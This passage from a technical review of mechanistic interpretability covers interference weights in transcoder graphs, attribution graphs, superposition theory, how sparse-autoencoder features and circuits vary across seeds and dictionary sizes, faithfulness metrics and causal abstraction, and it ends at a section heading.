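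The team used two measurements to sort useful connections from accidental ones. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, they estimate it as

½ w² × the average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability the model gives to that token. A large weight is ineffective if its target is never plausible when its source is active. For example, with s = 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 scores 0.00008, while a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.32.

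*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. For a weight to an output token, the change at each position is

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

where the last term counts only if that token is the right answer. After "IN", "utions" is never the right answer, so only the logarithm remains. It is negative for any positive weight, so removing the connection always improves the prediction, if only slightly. By the removal definition, this is an interference weight.

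Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the team ranked these weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens were also plausible endings in capitals. Sometimes the largest weights are helpful, as they were for a feature for Chinese text, where they went to a Chinese full stop and fragments of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, ranking by effectiveness moved irrelevant Arabic tokens down the list but left other harmful weights near the top.

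Some edges are hard to interpret even though they aren't accidental. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the line-break token is small. Its most negative weights come from other kinds of white space, on which it is sometimes weakly active. The team found that other position weights, which arrive through attention, nearly cancel the large positive ones. Attention also carries a signal that the text is code to both line breaks and other white space, and the negative weights keep the feature mostly off on the other white space. No single edge shows this mechanism, and the largest edges suggest a wrong explanation.

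### What remains after pruning

The team removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats (the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms).

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

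Removing 70% of the weights made predictions worse by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% made them worse by less than 0.1. Predictions became much worse when only 1% of the weights were left, which was close to the transformer's original number of parameters. Pruning by effectiveness worked far better than pruning by size, but even the graph with 50 million edges had 17 times as many weights as the transformer had parameters.

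A better filter would probably not solve the problem. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. The share was still tens of percent when the team counted only weights whose helpfulness was statistically clear, which means tens of millions of helpful weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

The count probably makes the graph look denser than it needs to be. Nearly half the weights are slightly helpful and most of the rest are slightly harmful, so many may be helpful by chance. The benefit is also concentrated in relatively few weights. If the individual effects add up, about 2.4% of the virtual weights would provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% would provide 99%. Even 2.4% is 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. The effects may not add up when many weights are removed at once.

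Supporters of the graph view can point out that labeling the nodes well did not make the connections readable. Even when the nodes at both ends are tokens, a description of one small layer is much longer than the list of weights it was meant to explain. But this doesn't support using the network's own neurons and heads instead, because a list of 2.9 million parameters is no easier to understand, even though it is shorter.

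Supporters of the feature view can reply that the team used the wrong features, since individual tokens may be too narrow. If the model sorts tokens by language or part of speech, one edge between two groups could replace thousands of edges between individual tokens. The team favours this explanation, and notes that some transcoder features, and probably the attention heads, have several meanings. As in the small network with two hidden coordinates, a graph can be dense in one set of coordinates and sparse in another.

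That reply is reasonable but hard to refute, because there is always another set of features to try. By the team's criterion, a better set is one in which nearly all connections between features are harmful or ineffective, so researchers can discard them. Nobody has found such a set for this model. So the original expectation, that knowing the features would make the edges readable, has failed in the simplest realistic case anyone has tested thoroughly. Whether it fails in the same way for larger models is unknown. This model had to fit 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions and was still improving when training stopped.

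Replacing features with weight components doesn't avoid the problem either. Components also interact through the residual stream, so the team expects similar interference in the virtual weights between them.

### Training for fewer connections

Researchers can train a model to have a sparse graph, as Gao and colleagues did with their weight-sparse transformers, instead of pruning a finished graph. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* argues that people can also understand individual weights in such models across all the training text, not just on one task.

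A forum post, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, applies a similar idea to the replacement network. During training, the method switches off most of the virtual weights between transcoder features, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. The researcher doesn't need to choose a cutoff for weak edges, because two features are either connected or not. The resulting global graph has much less interference, but it describes the transcoder rather than the original model. If the original model computes something through many small connections, training the transcoder to use only a few may hide this.

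*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results on weight-sparse transformers, then gives four lines of evidence that the pruning method can find circuits the model doesn't really use. It warns against judging methods only by how small a circuit is and how well it does the task, since both scores can improve while the explanation gets worse.

### One input at a time

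Anthropic developed attribution graphs largely to avoid interference weights. Each graph includes only the features active on one prompt, so an accidental connection between two features that are never active together won't appear in any graph. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which make 900 trillion possible pairs, but only about 235 are active on a token, and those make about 55,000 pairs.

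The triangle shows the difference. When only feature 1 is present, the graph for that input has one edge, from input 1 to output 1. It omits the two edges of −0.5 because they lead to outputs that are off. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the graph has four edges, including two of −0.5. Those two are interference, but they belong in the graph because they reduce both outputs from 1 to 0.5.

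A graph for one prompt is a *local* description. It may show that a feature for Texas led to "Austin", but not what that feature does on other prompts. A *global* description would have to hold for every input. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that transcoders can supply both. However, the global description relies on the virtual weights, which are the same for every input but contain interference.

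One way to build a global graph is to average the local ones. Ameisen and colleagues did roughly this by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two features are active together. For example, a weight of 2 with a factor of 0.1 scores 0.2, so it ranks below a weight of 0.01 with a factor of 50, which scores 0.5. This removes many accidental edges, but as *Circuit Insights* notes, the new scores can differ greatly from the original weights and depend on the text used to compute them.

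Averaging over active features also misses suppression. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the edge between them scores zero, even though it may be among the most important in the network. The August 2026 study partly addressed this by recalculating each feature's activation without the weight.

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to reach global claims with another method. They require that unused weight components can be removed in any combination, so that explanations of separate texts can be merged.

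### Influence without a function

An attribution graph also leaves out part of the computation on the prompt it describes. It records only how strongly each node influenced the next, not the rules for calculating each node's value, so one can't run it to get the output as one can with a computational graph. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their own graphs of weight components are attribution graphs, and that nobody could calculate the model's output from them without the model.

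For example, suppose that features A and B each add 1 to the input of a third feature. That feature passes on its total input if this exceeds a threshold, and otherwise stays at zero. Here is what it does with two different thresholds:

| Active features | Output with threshold 0.5 | Output with threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

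Either feature is enough at the lower threshold, but both have to be present at the higher one. On a prompt with both features, though, the attribution graphs are identical, with two edges of strength 1 leading to a node of strength 2. To predict what would happen without B, a researcher needs to know the threshold as well as the edges.

In this case the researcher could look the threshold up in the transcoder, which is itself a network that can be run. That would give a computational graph of the replacement, which may not match the original. For weight components, the missing rules are those of the MLP neurons and the attention softmax, where many components can interact. A preliminary study of the MLP neurons by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that the interactions may be simpler than in the worst case.

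The edge strengths can also be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate them from gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in the attention scores has almost no effect, so the edge looks weak even when removing the earlier component would redirect the head.

### Computing with more features than neurons

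So far, interference has looked like noise around a sparse set of real connections. Theoretical work on *computation in superposition* describes networks in which even the useful connections are spread out. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that receives m yes-or-no features, only a few of them active at once, and has to work out for every pair whether both are active. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, computing

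ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. The number of neurons then grows with the square of m.

Their design needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU. Later layers compute whether features 1 and 2 are both active by averaging all the neurons that read both. Suppose there are ten such neurons, one of which also reads feature 5. If only features 1 and 2 are active, all ten neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If only features 1 and 5 are active, just one of the ten outputs 1, so the average is 0.1 when it should be 0. With enough neurons and few active features, these errors become very small. The number of neurons grows at most roughly as m to the power of two-thirds, even when the input features themselves share dimensions.

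A graph of this network's neurons would be close to unreadable, because every neuron is used for many pairs and every pair uses many neurons. A graph of its features would be simple, with two edges leading into each result, if the researcher could recognise the small errors as errors. This is the best theoretical argument for using features as nodes. But errors build up over several layers, so the design includes extra layers to clean them up, and a faithful graph would have to include those steps too.

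Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairs available to later layers in much the same way. A graph could therefore have accidental nodes as well as accidental edges, because a result may be available even if nothing in the network uses it.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to derive the limit on how many features a network can compute like this. A design that can put 1,000 features into any order needs different parameter values for each order. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 orders, and specifying one takes about 8,500 bits. The parameters have to hold those bits, so Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes.

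At 32 bits each, the tiny transformer's 2.9 million parameters hold about 93 million bits, less than a third of a bit for each of its 331 million virtual weights. The virtual weights therefore can't be independent of one another, and the parameters are a much shorter exact description of them. But we can't tell by counting whether there is also a short description that a person would understand.

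These results concern yes-or-no features and very large networks, and they show what weights could do without showing what training produces. The evidence from trained toy networks is mixed. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found that small networks learn a method the two had used in their construction, in which inputs travel along separate channels for particular outputs, though the channels share neurons. Researchers who knew the channels could follow them. But *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a network to check every pair and found dense, overlapping circuits, even when the network had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron.

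## Whether either description is unique

If a network had one true set of features, or one true circuit for each behaviour, careful researchers should find the same one whatever dictionary size or random seed they use. Several teams have tested this for features, weight components and circuits, and none of the three passes every test.

### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged a dictionary, some of its features were replaced by several narrower ones, an effect called *feature splitting*. One feature had responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The larger dictionary had three features in its place, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded text. Feature splitting on its own need not be a problem, because a coarse description and a more detailed one can both be correct.

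Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries converge on one set of units as they grow. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and compared them by *stitching*, which means adding an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. This is possible because an autoencoder's output is a sum of contributions from its entries. If the error falls, the added entry carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the stitched dictionary contains the same information twice.

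Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of those 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and on text containing that phrase, the smaller dictionary's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's. So small dictionaries are incomplete, though a large enough one might not be.

But larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction, all perpendicular to one another. Six entries are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An autoencoder with room for nine can instead give each combination, such as "blue square", its own entry. One active entry incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two, as with the common pair in the triangle, so training favours nine entries even though the network has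 only six features.

To see whether real dictionaries do this, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an autoencoder whose inputs are the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. It represented each of 49,152 directions as a combination of about four directions from a more basic set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The more basic directions also resembled those in an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

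The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" is not just the sum of its parts, and the network may still use it as a unit. Leask and colleagues also didn't test the largest dictionaries. But as their dictionaries grew, they both added missing features and combined existing ones, so there may be no size at which a dictionary is both complete and atomic. The researchers advise choosing the size that suits the task.

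### The same data with a different seed

We might expect dictionaries of different sizes to differ, so a stricter check changes only the *seed*, which sets the random values that training starts from. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that training was robust to the choice.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 entries each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the entries to maximize average similarity, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In Pythia-160M, 42% of entries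 were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical one still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder, with a different seed, could have missed it.

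Agreement across seeds depends on the method. Longer training increased it, while larger dictionaries and more active entries per input reduced it. The older ReLU design produced more agreement than TopK, which partly explains why earlier work with ReLU and smaller dictionaries had found little disagreement.

The latest measurements show higher agreement between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. An average entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. They required only the decoder vectors to match, and used a different model and a smaller dictionary, so this doesn't contradict the lower figures. Most entries returned either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

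Removing the stable entries did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing the unstable ones. Unstable entries were active less often, so the team removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. The unstable entries also tended to concern spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries.

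But the unstable entries are not just noise. Together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, and each run divides that region up differently. Suppose that one autoencoder finds three perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another, trained on the same activations, finds these:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

These directions are also perpendicular to each other and of length one, and they span the same space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the usual threshold of 0.7, the two autoencoders have no matching directions.

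The shared region is large, though. The unstable entries span roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions by the team's measure, and regions of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. And a researcher who knows the region still doesn't know what the features in it are.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the entries that recurred most often. After brief further training, these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries and were more stable. That stability is useful for getting repeatable results, but it doesn't show that the stable entries are the network's own. A training method consistently biased towards, for example, "blue square" would produce the same artefact every time.

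### Weight components keep their number but not their identity

VPD should be less prone to splitting, because it requires that turning unimportant subcomponents on or off, in any combination, has little effect on the output. If it replaced one mechanism with ten narrow copies, each labelled important only on one kind of text, an adversary could switch the other nine back on and make the output far too large.

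Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving VPD between half and four times as many subcomponents as in their main decomposition, or about 19,000 to 156,000. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were live, which here means active at least once per million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 for the main decomposition uses a different threshold.) Sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. By contrast, nearly all features were live in transcoders with about 4,000 features and in those with about 32,000.

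They then looked for splitting directly. Among the live features of the smaller single-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one close match in the larger one, which suggests that the larger one had split them. For VPD's smallest and largest decompositions, the figure was 2.7%. This low figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, and VPD's subcomponents didn't match well between runs.

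The seed test makes this clear. For each piece in one run, the team found the most similar piece in a run with another seed, then averaged the cosine similarities:

| Pieces compared | Average similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoders, trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained to match each layer | 0.61 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
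| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD read or write vectors before training | 0.13 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is low because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read vectors times that of their write vectors. Each of these is about a half, so the product is about a quarter. VPD finds about the same number of subcomponents each time, but the subcomponents themselves differ. Ordinary transcoders have the opposite problem, since they are fairly consistent across seeds but change when the dictionary grows.

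Much of the transcoders' advantage comes from their training goal. When trained to match only the model's final output, as VPD is, they were no more consistent than VPD's vectors. Presumably many different sets of pieces can produce the same final output, but fewer can also reproduce the output of every earlier layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters. They suspect that there may be many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one, and they would give up some consistency for faithfulness. That preference is reasonable, but it means that a subcomponent with a neat label comes from one of several possible ways to divide the weights.

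### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to check completely. One network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and a single output. It was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

They ran every subgraph of this network alone, with everything else deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

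One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", but AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both labels fit every activation, and later neurons may be interpretable under either one.

Larger networks had more explanations, and no network had exactly one. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the count included only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

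The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the answer, and most researchers would prefer the smaller one. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring smaller circuits still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

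A network with one easy task also has a lot of spare capacity. When the team trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has far more to do, so its circuits might be more constrained. The team's largest experiment doesn't settle this, because it used a bigger network that still had only one simple task, telling handwritten zeros from ones. The team found 3,209 valid circuits in that network's last few layers alone.

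### A faithfulness score depends on the ablation

Circuits in language models rarely reproduce a behaviour perfectly, so researchers compare them by faithfulness scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that these scores depend heavily on details of the test. It compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

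Miller and colleagues' main case was the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference when they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. But they had described the circuit as a set of connections, and when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used values from another sentence instead of averages, or ablated at every position in the text. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit.

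The share of the model's logit difference that a circuit preserves also depends on whether we average or divide first. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.2 and 1.5. If we average first, the circuit preserves 2.35/2.5, or 94%. If we divide first, we get the mean of 80% and 150%, or 115%. In the real data, scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit and the model behave quite differently on many sentences, which the average doesn't show.

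Miller and colleagues argue that different ablations test for different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including any information that a name should come next. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what varies from sentence to sentence. Researchers who use zeros are therefore looking for a circuit that both produces a name and picks the right one, while those who use averages are looking only for how the right name is picked.

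This explains why ACDC, the automatic search for circuits, did poorly when it used values from corrupted prompts to test small transformers built to run known programs. One of these programs calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. A connection in it carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt, so swapping in the value from another prompt changes nothing and the search rightly discards the connection. But the answer key included it, because setting it to zero does cause damage. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key that matched the ablation, all three search methods they tried scored perfectly.

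Researchers can resolve disagreements that come from asking different questions if they state the ablation as part of the claim, and test connections when the circuit consists of connections. Other disagreements would remain, since Méloux and colleagues used a single procedure throughout and still found 85 circuits.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Another approach is to guess what algorithm a network might use to solve a task, then look for parts of the network that correspond to the algorithm's variables. This approach is based on the theory of *causal abstraction*, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for interpretability, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding parts of the network.

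XOR again provides an example, because there are at least two ways to compute it:

| Inputs | A or B | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm works out "A or B" and "not both" and checks whether both are true. The other works out "A but not B" and "B but not A" and checks whether either is true. To test whether the network implements the first algorithm, we run the algorithm on the inputs 0, 0 but give "A or B" the value it has on 1, 0, which makes the algorithm output 1. We then run the network on 0, 0 and overwrite the neurons that supposedly hold "A or B" with their activations on 1, 0. The network passes this test if it also outputs 1. The share of such tests that it passes is its *interchange intervention accuracy*.

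Méloux and colleagues tried both algorithms on their small XOR network. Both matched it perfectly, and 159 different assignments of the algorithms' variables to neurons gave 100% accuracy. So the strictest causal test in common use didn't show which algorithm the network was running, or which neurons were running it.

A variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers usually apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and look for the variable there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved more generally that if this map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm that solves the task is a perfect abstraction of almost any network that solves it.

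The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and compute the values of the algorithm's variables. Because every output is reachable, the map can then convert a changed variable into activations that produce the required output, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network contributes little.

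In practice, the researchers didn't need the fifth assumption. They took Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the indirect object task at all, and trained alignment maps to match the models to a simple algorithm for the task. The algorithm has one variable, for whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse. With a nonlinear map, the untrained models reached 100% accuracy.

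Researchers can prevent this by allowing only linear maps. These can rotate the activations but not bend them, so a variable has to lie along directions that are already there. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. The restriction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, so this kind of circuit explanation depends on a claim from the feature side about how networks store information.

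Some models store information nonlinearly, and linear maps will miss it. But once nonlinear maps are allowed, nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated they can be. Requiring linear maps doesn't guarantee a unique answer either, since the 159 assignments for XOR all satisfy an even stricter rule, that each variable has its own group of neurons.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn that map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs, so it is less damaging than it may sound. In another of the team's tasks, one candidate algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy whatever map they used, probably because their nonlinear map wasn't powerful enough. Simpler maps were enough as training went on, so reporting the map's complexity along with the accuracy is more informative than reporting accuracy alone.

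### Does a description have to be unique?

Some researchers think an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers could similarly accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard a dictionary as a practical way to divide up activations, not as a list of the features a model truly uses.

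Each of the two XOR algorithms correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the neurons assigned to its variables, so a person who only wants to control the network could use either. But the comparison with physics holds only if the explanations agree in every case, and researchers usually test theirs on a limited set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues argue that a method's practical success doesn't show when it will keep working. Two circuits that both fit the tested prompts may make different predictions about a new jailbreak, and the tests give no reason to trust one over the other.

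Others want to tighten the criteria. Full causal abstraction, unlike the usual accuracy score, requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with a justification for anything left out. VPD is stricter in a similar way because it requires that unused parts be removable in any combination. This rules out lookup tables and excessive splitting, but the seed test shows that many decompositions still meet the requirement.

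Better data may help more than stricter tests. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the topic changes in every pair where the sentiment does.

The phrase "apart from their order and scale" suggests a more modest goal. Uniqueness always allows for some differences that we agree to ignore, such as the order in which two dictionaries list the same features. In the small network with two hidden numbers and no ReLU, any two axes describe the hidden vector equally well. Because the network determines only the plane, even a better method could not identify a correct pair of axes.

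*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes looking for what stays the same when the details change. Unstable autoencoder features occupy a stable region, and in the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied, the algorithm for indirect objects stayed much the same while the heads carrying out its steps changed. Descriptions at that level may be reproducible where lists of features or heads are not, but they are less specific. Someone who wants to remove one fact from a model, or to find the head responsible for an error, needs the details that vary.

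## Whether structure in activations reveals the computation

Even if every dictionary contained the same features, the network might not compute with them. Autoencoders learn from activation vectors, which depend on both the input text and the network. A pattern in the vectors may come from the text and pass through the network without any later layer using it.

### Patterns that no later layer uses

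*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes *features of the activations*, which give the shortest description of the vectors at a layer, from *features of the model*, which give the simplest graph of the whole computation. The post argues that methods examining one layer in isolation will probably find features of the activations.

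In a simplified version of one of its examples, a network adds two numbers, x and y, and every pair in its data happens to satisfy y = x². The pairs lie on a curve, and an autoencoder with enough entries could give each short stretch of the curve its own entry. But the network doesn't use the curve. It still outputs 4 when given (1, 3), which isn't on the curve. Someone who thought the network computed a position on the curve wouldn't know what output to expect from that pair.

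The network's own calculations also create patterns that it doesn't use. For example, three neurons are enough to square the numbers 0 to 3:

h = (ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2))

output = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

When x is 3, h is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 9. The output depends only on h's component along (1, 2, 2), but nothing in the activations (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) would lead an autoencoder trained only on them to pick out that direction. In this network, a person could find it by looking at the output weights. The Apollo researchers expect much more difficulty in, say, a layer whose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function. An autoencoder might find many directions there that seem related to a real task but that no later layer uses.

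Trained and randomised models get similar interpretability scores, which is some evidence that text alone can produce interpretable features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that the gap was narrower for larger models. Scores were close to chance when they removed the regularities of the text by giving a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

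Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained models were less tied to particular tokens. That difference is better evidence of learning than the average interpretability score.

A dictionary can also fit the activations perfectly without matching the variables the network uses, as the earlier dictionary with an entry for "blue square" did. Suppose researchers study a layer's activations on twenty images of red and blue cubes and eggs, which also differ in minor ways, such as texture. A large enough dictionary could even give each image its own entry and reconstruct all twenty activations perfectly, but it would have no entry for a twenty-first image.

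Dictionaries like these can still be useful. If the network treats all blue eggs alike, researchers can test it on each kind of object instead of on every possible image. Networks also memorise some facts one by one, such as celebrities' birthdays, and a separate entry for each of these is appropriate. But a dictionary may contain an entry for a single data point whether or not the network memorised it.

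### Memorised inputs and skipped steps

Whether structure in activations matches the computation matters more for transcoders than for autoencoders, as Olah (2025) explains in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. An autoencoder that divides up a vector oddly still describes what the vector contains, but a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, so it can get the right result by a method the network doesn't use.

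Olah's toy network turns each number in a list into its absolute value. Two neurons per number can do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and transcoders trained on random inputs learned the same solution. Olah then made one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature specifically for that input, although the network treats it like any other. The usual solution needs three active features for this input, but the new feature handles it alone, which reduces the sparsity penalty. Such features appeared only with both repetition and pressure towards sparsity.

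As an example, take a feature that adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, applies a ReLU and writes the result to all three outputs:

| First three inputs | Network's output | Output of this feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The feature is exactly right on the repeated input, but reducing one number in that input reduces all three outputs. To discourage this, Olah compares the *Jacobians* of the network and the transcoder, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At the repeated input, the part of the network's table for these three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the feature's has ones everywhere. When Olah penalised such differences during training, the memorised feature disappeared, though some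 of the other features were still slightly off.

This may not work as well in real models. A transcoder can sometimes avoid the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may not be desirable either, because a network in superposition has many small entries in its Jacobian that are side effects of features sharing neurons. Olah calls the work very preliminary.

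Cross-layer transcoders can also skip intermediate steps. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* tests this on a hand-built two-layer network. The network takes four values, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks whether both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder matched both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs without activating any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Single-layer transcoders can't write to later layers, and they used the intermediate results, as the network does.

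The usual sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it treats all of a feature's write vectors as one long vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2, so its penalty is half that of four separate features. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Single-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had roughly the same number in every layer.

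The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about real models. When Gemma 2 completes a well-known phrase in the MIT software licence with "sell", the single-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph has no such features, which suggested that the model had memorised the phrase. The steering result favours the single-layer graph, but nobody knows the true mechanism. The researchers propose penalising each write vector separately, but a commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers.

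### Circles for days and months

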